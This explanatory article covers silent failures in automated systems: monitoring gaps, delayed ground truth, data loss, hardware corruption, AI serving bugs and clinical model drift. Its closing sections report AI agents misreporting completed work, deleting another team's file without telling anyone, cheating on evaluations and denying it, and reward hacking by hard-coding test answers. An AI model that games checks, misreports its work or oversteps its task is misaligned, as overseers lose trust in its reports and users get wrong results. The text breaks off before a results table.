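# Silent failures in automated systems and how they are detected when human checking is reduced

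## What a silent failure is and how checking limits it

A silent failure is a wrong or missing result from an automated system that raises no error signal anyone acts on, so people and other programs keep using the output as though it were right. A loud failure produces a crash, an error message or an alert that prompts someone to respond. Silent failures become harder to find when people stop reading every output, but much of the saving from automation comes from not having to read them all.

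Suppose an insurer's software decides 10,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses 1% of them. A hundred people get a prompt letter telling them they have no cover when they do. Some will argue, but others will assume the insurer knows its own policies. Meanwhile, pages load in under a second, the service stays up all month, and the logs contain no error codes, so the engineers' screens look the same as they would if all 10,000 decisions were right.

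Say the cause is an out-of-date entry in a table of policy codes, which makes the software treat one kind of renewed policy as lapsed. The table entry is the fault, the refusal is the wrong output, and the harm is that the claimant pays for the repair or goes without it. The entry may sit in the table for months before a claim under that code arrives and is wrongly refused, and the refusal does little harm if a clerk spots it before the letter goes out. But correcting that refusal leaves the table entry as it was, so the next claim under that code will also be wrongly refused.

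Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a system, has its own names for these steps. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out what became the field's standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. An error in this sense can therefore remain inside the system without causing a failure. People who measure decisions and predictions usually use "error" to mean a wrong output, as in "error rate", the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. This everyday sense is more useful for discussing review.

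The word "silent" causes worse confusion. To a dependability engineer, a fail-silent component gives either correct service or none, which is nearly the opposite of the insurer's problem. A fail-silent claims system would have sent no letters when it failed. Avižienis and colleagues likewise use "silent failure" to mean that no service arrives. Their closest term for the wrong refusals is "unsignaled content failure", where the information is wrong and no warning comes with it. Specialists also differ in how they use "fail-silent". *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that most writers on vehicles use it to mean "no output after a failure", but one of them also used it for a component that keeps working in a reduced mode.

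### Why ordinary monitoring misses a wrong answer

Engineers mostly monitor a service by measuring whether it responds, how quickly, and with what codes. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services, recommends measuring four "golden signals": latency (the time a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the system is). It counts as an error a response that carries the code for success but has the wrong content, much like the insurer's case. Counting failure codes will catch requests that fail completely, but according to the chapter, only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content. These tests send a request through the whole system and compare the result with one known to be right. The insurer could run such a test with a made-up claim, but it would expose the fault only if the claim happened to use the outdated policy code.

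The other signals don't show whether a decision is right. A refusal takes the same fraction of a second either way, and software returns an error code when one of its own checks fails, but here every check passes. A service can therefore run perfectly while its decisions are wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, accordingly separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended.

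*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) described a related problem in cloud systems, in which faults harm applications but failure detectors do not register them. With generative AI, the content of the output can be the only thing wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classified 14.5% of severe incidents at Microsoft, by main symptom, as "invalid inference", meaning that the model ran and the service returned a bad result without an error. Faulty processors, for example, could turn answers into gibberish. Users often had to report these incidents themselves.

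Sometimes a failure produces a signal that nobody reads. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent, an AI system that runs scheduled jobs, calls tools and sends its owner the results. In one incident, a component could not find a file it needed and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the entry. A companion feature never ran, which is the "missing result" half of the definition. More than 4,000 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents, and in roughly 70% of cases the user discovered the failure by looking at the output. Wu studied one system with one owner and chose the incidents because they were silent, so the 70% figure describes how such failures were discovered there, not how common they are. The detection delay, meaning the time or the number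 of outputs between the start of a failure and its discovery, ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

Adding more alerts also adds false alarms, which are warnings raised when nothing is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that 11.0% of the generative-AI incidents that monitors reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. Google warns that people who get too many alerts begin to skim them and then miss a real one.

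### The correct answer comes late, or never

To find the hundred wrong refusals, someone needs the correct answer for each case, as established by later events or a trusted independent judgement. Sometimes even the correct answer is open to argument. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its written specification and still fail its users because the specification was wrong, and that people may recognise the failure only from its consequences.

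More often the answer is clear enough but arrives late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait between making a decision and learning its outcome the "blind period". For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they didn't make. For insurance claims it lasts months to years, and for some clinical predictions it lasts years. In interviews for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), one machine-learning engineer said the delay was always at least two weeks. To get answers sooner, another engineer's organisation hired freelancers to label about twenty cases a day by hand.

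A delay in learning the right answers is tolerable if it is unrelated to what the system decided or what the right answer was. The measured error rate is then only out of date, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains. The problem is more serious when the decision determines which answers ever arrive. A lender can learn about repayment only from the people it accepted. Similarly, judges deciding on bail can observe reoffending before trial only among the defendants they release. Statisticians call such data "selective labels".

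*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example of where this can lead. The deployed model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Refitting the model to those results alone pushes its parameter to the most extreme value allowed, because the data contain no refusals that could count against that value. The insurer also lacks evidence, though of a different sort. A refusal closes the file, so unless the claimant appeals or somebody reviews the decision, the correct answer never enters the insurer's records.

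### How many errors get past a reviewer

The direct remedy is to have people check outputs before they take effect. How much that achieves depends on four quantities: the number of outputs N, the error rate p, the review fraction r (the share of outputs that a person checks) and the catch rate s (the share of the wrong outputs examined that a reviewer or an automatic check flags). Of the N outputs, N × p are wrong. Reviewers see a fraction r of those and flag a fraction s of what they see, so they stop N × p × r × s. The remainder are escaped errors, wrong outputs that pass every check and take effect:

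**escaped errors = N × p × (1 − r × s)**

For the insurer, N is 10,000 and p is 1%. Reviewers' catch rates vary a good deal, so the 70% used here is only illustrative. If reviewers check every claim, 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.7) = 30 errors go undetected. If they check only a tenth of the claims, 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 93 go undetected.

| Review fraction | Claims reviewed | Errors caught (s = 70%) | Errors escaped (s = 70%) | Errors escaped (s = 90%) |
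|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 35 | 65 | 55 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7 | 93 | 91 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Full review still misses 30 wrong refusals, so having a person check everything is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Cutting review to a tenth roughly triples the number missed. To cut review that far and still miss only 30, the insurer would need to reduce the system's error rate from 1% to about 0.32%. Raising the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 90% would catch twenty more wrong refusals a month under full review, but only two more under 10% review.

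The formula rests on assumptions that a real office may not meet. One is that the insurer picks claims for review at random. Fewer errors escape than the formula gives if staff are good at picking out suspicious claims, and more may escape if they pick claims that are quick to review. Other assumptions are that someone corrects every caught error in time, that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one, and that all errors are equally easy to spot. The result is also an average. Even if errors occurred independently, the 93 would rise or fall by about ten from month to month, and errors from a shared cause come in clumps, which makes the swings larger.

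Clumping also helps the reviewer in a way the formula leaves out. The formula counts each catch as saving one claim, but if a caught refusal leads an engineer to fix the outdated table entry, that catch saves every later claim under the same code. Seven catches a month may therefore save far more than seven claims, provided somebody asks why each refusal happened.

These quantities can also change over time. The error rate can rise through distribution shift, a change in the cases a system receives or in how those cases relate to the correct answers. An organisation can estimate the error rate before launch in shadow mode, which means running the system on live cases and recording its outputs without using them. The catch rate can fall through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. One way to measure the catch rate is to insert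 known errors, called seeded errors, and see whether reviewers or monitors catch them. The reviewer can also be a model judge, an AI model that grades another system's outputs, which also has a catch rate.

### Evaluation blindness, and how often failures are silent

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines the problem more broadly. A measurement is blind to a class of failure if it gives a value indistinguishable from a healthy system's while the system is failing, and no other signal flags the discrepancy. A measurement can be a monitoring dashboard, a test score or the loss curve that engineers watch while they train a model. In the formal version, each deployed measurement has a range of values that it takes when the system is healthy. The detectability of a failing state is 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its range and 0 if none does. At 0, the failure stays hidden until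 someone adds a measurement, audits the outputs by hand or encounters the harm.

Bajaj then divides the blind cases into incidental and structural ones. Blindness is incidental if an available signal would have exposed the failure but nobody had set up the monitor, as when a company never scans a chatbot's replies for personal data. It is structural if no function of the available signals could distinguish the failing state from a healthy one. An experiment by Solozobov provides a clear example of structural blindness. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a public set of about 590,000 transactions and tested indicators that don't require knowledge of outcomes. The indicators detected every change that altered the incoming transactions, but missed the one that altered only the link between the transactions' appearance and fraud.

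An incidental gap can be closed with a monitor that people already know how to build, while a structural gap needs a new kind of evidence, such as confirmed outcomes or independent expert judgement. The line between the two depends on what evidence counts as available. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a miscalculation in a widely used library for training language models, which no loss or reward curve revealed. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification that anyone could have read earlier.

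Bajaj also collected 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a complaint revealed the failure. These figures exclude another 14 incidents in the collection that are composites. The silent share ranged from none of the four infrastructure incidents to all five incidents in which the evaluation system itself had failed. Those five are silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

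Either way, the figure does not estimate how often AI systems in general fail silently. Bajaj chose the incidents from public sources, which over-represent severe cases that ended in court or before a regulator. Even a random sample of 36 would leave a margin of error from about 37% to 68%. One person also assigned all the labels, and some are hard to follow. For example, the paper opens with the New York lawyer who filed a brief citing six non-existent cases from ChatGPT. It presents this as a failure that set off no alert, but the dataset labels the incident "delayed", not "silent". An outside annotator agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 incidents checked, but the check did not cover whether the failures were silent. Bajaj discloses that the annotator had written a paper that the work cites.

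Company records give lower figures for a roughly comparable measure, the share of incidents found by people. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents between June 2020 and February 2024, against 13.7% for other cloud services. They attributed part of the gap to immature products, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues found that automatic detection caught 74% of 156 severe incidents on a platform that runs large language models, leaving about a quarter for people to find. These records include many loud failures that would never reach a court. Slowdowns and failed deployments made up over 85% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues sorted by symptom. A customer who reports an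 incident may well be reporting an error message, so "found by a person" is a broader category than "silent".

A silent failure enters any of these collections only after someone has found it. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing, and readers cannot tell from the record how many there are. Wu calls this distortion "surviving-silence bias."

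## How errors pass unnoticed through data, software and hardware

The insurer's wrong refusals come from a bad table entry, which an engineer could read and correct. Other silent failures start in places few people look at, such as an automated file transfer, a line of error-handling code, or a processor that occasionally miscalculates.

### Records lost in transfer

In the autumn of 2020, laboratories in England sent their positive Covid-19 results to Public Health England (PHE), which compiled the daily case count. An automated process loaded the files into PHE's systems, and the cases then went to the contact tracers at NHS Test and Trace. The problem began when a file exceeded the maximum size for the transfer, according to Computer Weekly's *Technical glitch causes nearly 16,000 Covid-19 cases to go unreported*. The BBC traced the limit to Excel's old .xls format, which holds about 65,000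 rows on a sheet, so results that didn't fit were left off.

The Health Secretary told Parliament that 15,841 positive COVID-19 test results had gone missing over eight days (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*). Public Health England gave the dates as 25 September to 2 October and said most of the missing cases came from the last few days (*PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*, 2020).

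The rows that did fit were genuine results, so the daily figure was too low but still believable. Everyone who tested positive still got their result, so patients had no reason to complain. The people at risk were their contacts, who couldn't know that a call from a tracer was overdue.

The New European reported that Public Health England itself found the problem on the night of Friday 2 October and had passed every case to contact tracers by 1am on Saturday. By then the oldest cases were more than a week late. A reconciliation check, which compares the number of records sent with the number received, would have shown the gap on the first day.

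### Errors that code hides

A program that cannot finish a step usually raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal flow until other code handles it. Programmers often "catch" exceptions so that one failed step doesn't bring down a whole service, and have the code return a substitute such as a zero, an empty list or yesterday's figure. The substitute is in the expected format, so the next program accepts it. If the insurer's software cannot reach the policy database, for example, its code might return an empty list. The next step would then refuse the claim, because the code returns the same empty list for someone who never bought cover.

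In a personal-assistant agent that Wu documented, the audits meant to find errors hid some of them. The audits checked a list of conditions that should always hold. A check could fail, meaning that a condition was broken, or end in an error, meaning that the check itself had crashed. The function that summarised the results counted only the failures, so the audit printed "all invariants hold" even though some checks had crashed and tested nothing.

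In a later incident, the code for 67 checks was stored under one field name, but the program that ran the checks read a different one. For months, the program found no code to run and recorded a pass each time, because empty code finishes without an error. The problem was discovered when a sabotage test, which deliberately breaks something to confirm that a check fails, was run on a new check and the check passed.

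Code can also pass on an error without its cause. The agent's backup model provider was refusing requests because daytime jobs had used up the free quota. The provider's reply gave this reason, but one program wrapped the reply in a generic "502" error, the next never read the text inside, and the last kept only the error code and a standard phrase. If a language model had come next, it might have turned what was left into a plausible report.

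Public data services can hide mistakes in a similar way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. It sent each API a search with the correct filter and others with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the 15 ignored a wrong name and returned a success code with the unfiltered count and no warning. One of the wrong names was "organism=human", for a US biological database whose documented form is "human[orgn]". If a service ignores that filter, a program searching for human data gets a count for every species.

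Ignoring unknown filters lets older and newer programs work with the same service. But when this produces a wrong count, AI agents tend to use it. In a benchmark of silent faults, seven open models gave wrong answers 74% of the time when nothing checked the count, with individual models ranging from 32% to 87%.

### Processors that give wrong results

Most software relies on the assumption that a processor either works or visibly stops. *Cores that don't count* (2021), a paper from Google, reported that this assumption was no longer safe. A very small number of cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions, passed the manufacturer's tests but later made occasional mistakes, with no symptom except the wrong result. Google's engineers called these cores "mercurial". A small change to a program could greatly alter how often the mistakes appeared.

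*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), from Facebook (now Meta), describes one such defect. An application that decompressed files first computed each file's size, and one faulty core could return a size of zero. The application treated those files as empty and skipped them, so they were missing from the output. The machine's logs showed no errors. Engineers had to work backwards from the missing files to the core, and tracing this kind of error can take months. Facebook later found hundreds of faulty processors.

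Memory and storage commonly carry extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed. Arithmetic is harder to protect, because the result of a multiplication does not show whether it is right. The most direct test is to repeat the calculation, but doing this every time roughly doubles the work.

Meta (2025) reported about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that had worried engineers earlier. Some defects appear only with particular data, voltages or temperatures, or after months of wear. One of Meta's testing tools takes 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, so a core that becomes defective just after its test could produce wrong results for weeks, although Meta also runs faster tests alongside normal work. The problem affects chips from more than one manufacturer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists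 silent corruption among the failures that Meta had to resolve when it added AMD chips to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's.

Training a large AI model is especially vulnerable to hardware errors because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks or months. At each step, the chips compute and pool gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers), so a wrong gradient from one chip affects the whole model. The effect is sometimes easy to see. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traced sudden jumps in the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, to a single faulty chip.

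Errors caused by defective hardware are often much harder to see. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each one and on a healthy machine. They used software that makes healthy machines agree exactly, so any difference had to come from the defect. Three of the 15 made no mistakes in the first experiment, while the worst got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one kind of calculation. Within a single training step, the error in the gradients was never more than about 5% of their size.

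Over many steps, the models trained on faulty machines drifted towards different weights while their loss stayed similar. Different weights with the same loss may work just as well, so the drift alone doesn't prove harm. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, most faulty machines produced results about as good as those from the healthy machine, but some caused loss spikes that in a few cases ruined the model.

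A steady loss does not rule out hidden damage to a model. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits during 1% of training steps in two small models, targeting one part of the calculation at a time. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine which earlier words a model draws on, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults in several other parts caused bigger jumps in the loss that mostly faded. The faults were artificial, each corrupting 100,000 values at once, and the models had only around 130 million parameters, so the effects in a large model could be quite different.

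Google's first *Gemini* report (2023) estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system immediately repeated any training step whose metrics looked suspicious and compared the chips' intermediate results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. The system identified a failing chip within a few minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. Because it repeats a step only when a metric looks wrong, it could miss some faults, such as those in the attention queries and keys, and the true rate may be higher.

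### Faults in serving an AI model

Even when the chips work correctly, a trained model can give bad answers if the software around it sends requests to the wrong servers or mishandles the model's output. In August and September 2025, three such bugs overlapped at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company explained them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

On 5 August, a bug began sending some of the shorter requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing those servers for inputs of up to a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the misrouted requests got worse answers. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic caused more misrouting, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude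 Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, and a speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

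The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that the most probable token was sometimes dropped because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

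Users noticed the errors before Anthropic's tests detected them. The company found the early complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It began rolling out fixes on 2 September, four weeks after the routing bug appeared.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test score may hardly change, and the scores were also noisy. At first, the routing bug affected too few requests to change an average much. Even if every misrouted request had failed outright, accuracy across all requests would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. And because the bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, the complaints didn't point to one cause.

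Anthropic then built evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run them continuously on the live system, where they could catch routing errors. It added a test for unexpected characters before deployment. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

Seven months later, users again reported worse answers, this time in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced the problem to three changes in the products. The company could immediately confirm that the servers running the models were unaffected. Two of the changes were deliberate choices that turned out badly. One reduced the default for how long the model reasons, and the other instructed the model to write less, which lowered one evaluation score by 3%.

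The other was a bug in how the software cleared the model's old reasoning. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, the software was supposed to clear this reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, which lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Two unrelated internal experiments had made it harder to reproduce.

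### Why bug records contain few silent faults

The bias that Wu described also affects issue trackers, the public lists where users and developers report bugs. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, argue that trackers under-record silent faults because nothing flags them. Their catalogue covers gateways, programs that pass requests between an application and several AI providers. Two of its five entries are silent faults.

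One silent fault occurred when many conversations shared a single store of message histories. Simultaneous updates could overwrite each other, and the backup model then received fragments of other conversations. A measure of continuity was nearly perfect with five conversations at once but fell to about 28% with 100. Every request still returned a success code. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because they were running a benchmark that measured whether conversations stayed consistent.

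The other silent fault was reported on a public tracker. A gateway gave several simultaneous tool calls the same number, so the receiving program joined their contents into one garbled string. That string caused an error on the next turn, and developers spent some time looking for a network problem before one of them inspected the raw data. If the string had happened to be valid, the fault might not have been reported.

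The argument is plausible, but five entries cannot show how many silent faults go unrecorded. The method also favoured visible faults, since Pandey and Singh searched the trackers for phrases such as "connection timeout" and rejected general complaints that a model had got worse. Their claim that silent faults are the most severe has less support, because one of the loud faults in the catalogue could lock a customer out until someone intervened.

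### Where one component hands over to another

In each of these failures, the next component accepted a wrong or incomplete result because its form was valid. The shortened Covid-19 file was still readable, and an empty list is a valid answer to a search. In many cases every component met its own specification, but one was built on a wrong assumption about another. The faulty core and the compiler bug are exceptions, because a component was broken. Even so, the program that received the bad file size worked as designed, since skipping an empty file is normally correct.

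Engineers can test each component separately and find nothing wrong, because some bugs appear only when components interact. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning arose from the interaction between Claude Code's management of the conversation, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. Anthropic later tested whether an AI code reviewer could find the bug when also given the code of the other components involved. Claude Opus 4.7 found it, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

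## How predictive models and AI agents give wrong answers that look right

The insurer's outdated table entry and the miscalculating processors were defects that an engineer could find by looking in the right place. A predictive model can give wrong answers without any such defect. It learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones, and it returns a score in the usual format whether or not the patterns still hold. Language models are even harder to check because their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones.

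### When new cases differ from the old ones

Suppose the insurer trains a model on five years of settled claims to detect fraud. Each claim has features x, such as the amount and the type of damage, and a correct answer y, honest or fraudulent. The training data reflect how often each kind of claim arrives, P(x), and how likely each answer is for a given kind of claim, P(y | x). Distribution shift is a change in P(x), P(y | x), or both.

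If the insurer starts to cover electric bicycles, P(x) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Claims for battery fires come in, and the model scores them even though its training data included none. P(y | x) changes if fraudsters begin to attach convincing fake photographs, which is called concept drift. Claims with photographs look the same as before but are no longer fairly safe. Statistical tests on the incoming claims can often detect covariate shift, but concept drift may not change the data they test, which is why Solozobov's indicators missed it in card transactions.

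Concept drift can also come from good clinical practice. In an example from *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, one hospital intervenes earlier than another, so fewer of its patients deteriorate from the same physical state. A model trained at the slower hospital would overstate the risk for patients at the faster one.

Some shift in the data is normal. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The later data differed substantially from the training data and kept changing throughout. *Validation is not enough* (2026) argues that a single test before launch cannot show that a clinical model will stay reliable, since treatment, record-keeping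 and computer systems all change afterwards.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examines a risk algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. With the cut-off set at the highest-risk tenth of patients, correctly flagged patients fell from 1.8% to 1.4% of all patients. The list of flagged patients is just as long when the ranking is poor, so a doctor reading it would see nothing odd. Worse predictions may not explain the whole fall, because correct flags also become rarer when the predicted outcome becomes less common.

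### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with actual cases of sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis independently of the model, using national surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure, and found it in 2,552 stays.

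With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would have a 50% chance.

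A missed case of sepsis is harder to notice than a false alarm because nothing appears on the screen, just as with a healthy patient. At Michigan, 5.4% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert only slightly lowered the chance that a patient had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the cases) whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

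Epic had reported much better results, partly because it used billing codes to define sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the Michigan researchers accepted Epic's analysis but considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

The model also relied on a misleading input, antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the drugs predict sepsis well in old records. They are much less useful as an early warning, because the doctor already suspects an infection when ordering them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the poor results.

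The Covid-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which could explain the higher share. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the alerts may have been correct. Nurses noticed the extra alerts, but they might not have noticed if the model had started to miss more cases.

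Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the new version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

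The threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, on a scale of 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases there caught about 42% of all cases.

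### What a good average can hide

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the untuned second version of a sepsis prediction model, run in shadow mode on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall and 67% among patients over 69, but only 35% among those under 34.

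The youngest group had only 54 of the 1,049 cases. If the model had caught 62% of those as well, its overall detection rate would have risen by little more than one percentage point, so someone watching only the overall rate would not have noticed the problem. Because the group is so small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 48%, but even 48% is well below the average.

The missed cases weren't visible in the AUC either, which was 0.87 for the youngest patients and 0.86 for all patients. A group's AUC measures only whether its sick members tend to score higher than its healthy ones, which was true of the young patients. But young patients scored low in general, so most of those with sepsis never reached the alert threshold of 25.

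The way researchers count predictions can also make a model look better than it is. Most studies judge a sepsis model once per patient. Tuttle and colleagues first did this by taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Ward staff could not choose scores that way, because they don't know when sepsis will start. The team then repeated the test as a nurse would experience it. Every hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight.

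Counted this way, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alarms per correct alert rose from six to 24. When the researchers also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. With muting, an early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted individual predictions with a 12-hour window, the AUC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85. They used locally tuned models and a different method, so the 0.62 may not apply to other hospitals.

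### Invented facts and false reports of completion

A language model picks probable words, and a probable sentence can be false. Bajaj describes an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Many companies give refunds after the fact, so the passenger had little reason to doubt the answer. But the airline had no such policy, and nothing in its system compared the chatbot's answers with the real policies. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable.

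True information can lead a model to invent something if nobody labels the information's source. In the personal-assistant agent that Wu studied, one job gave a model a list of research papers relevant to the owner's software project. The model inferred that the project had shipped and announced a public release, with a version number that existed only in the project's internal log. Another time, the agent's software saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and told the owner to change a security setting on the computer.

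An agent can also report work as done when it wasn't. A weekly review job in Wu's agent was supposed to ask a language model for a summary. When the request failed, a simple backup program filled the report with leftover headings, without using a language model. The status file still listed the model as the writer, because the code recorded that on every run. The report looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

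Agents can also leave important facts out of a report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check of the disk would have shown success because the space was free.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model can appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test.

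### Passing the test without doing the task

Programmers often give an AI agent a set of automated tests and accept its code if the tests pass. Suppose the task is to write a program that calculates insurance premiums, and the tests check three customers. The agent can write a program that stores the three expected answers and returns them for those customers. The tests pass, but every other customer gets a wrong premium. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward for a task without doing it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks that make such cheating easy, including by letting agents edit the test files.

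Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models and counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. These are some of the results, including three that Faisal reported:

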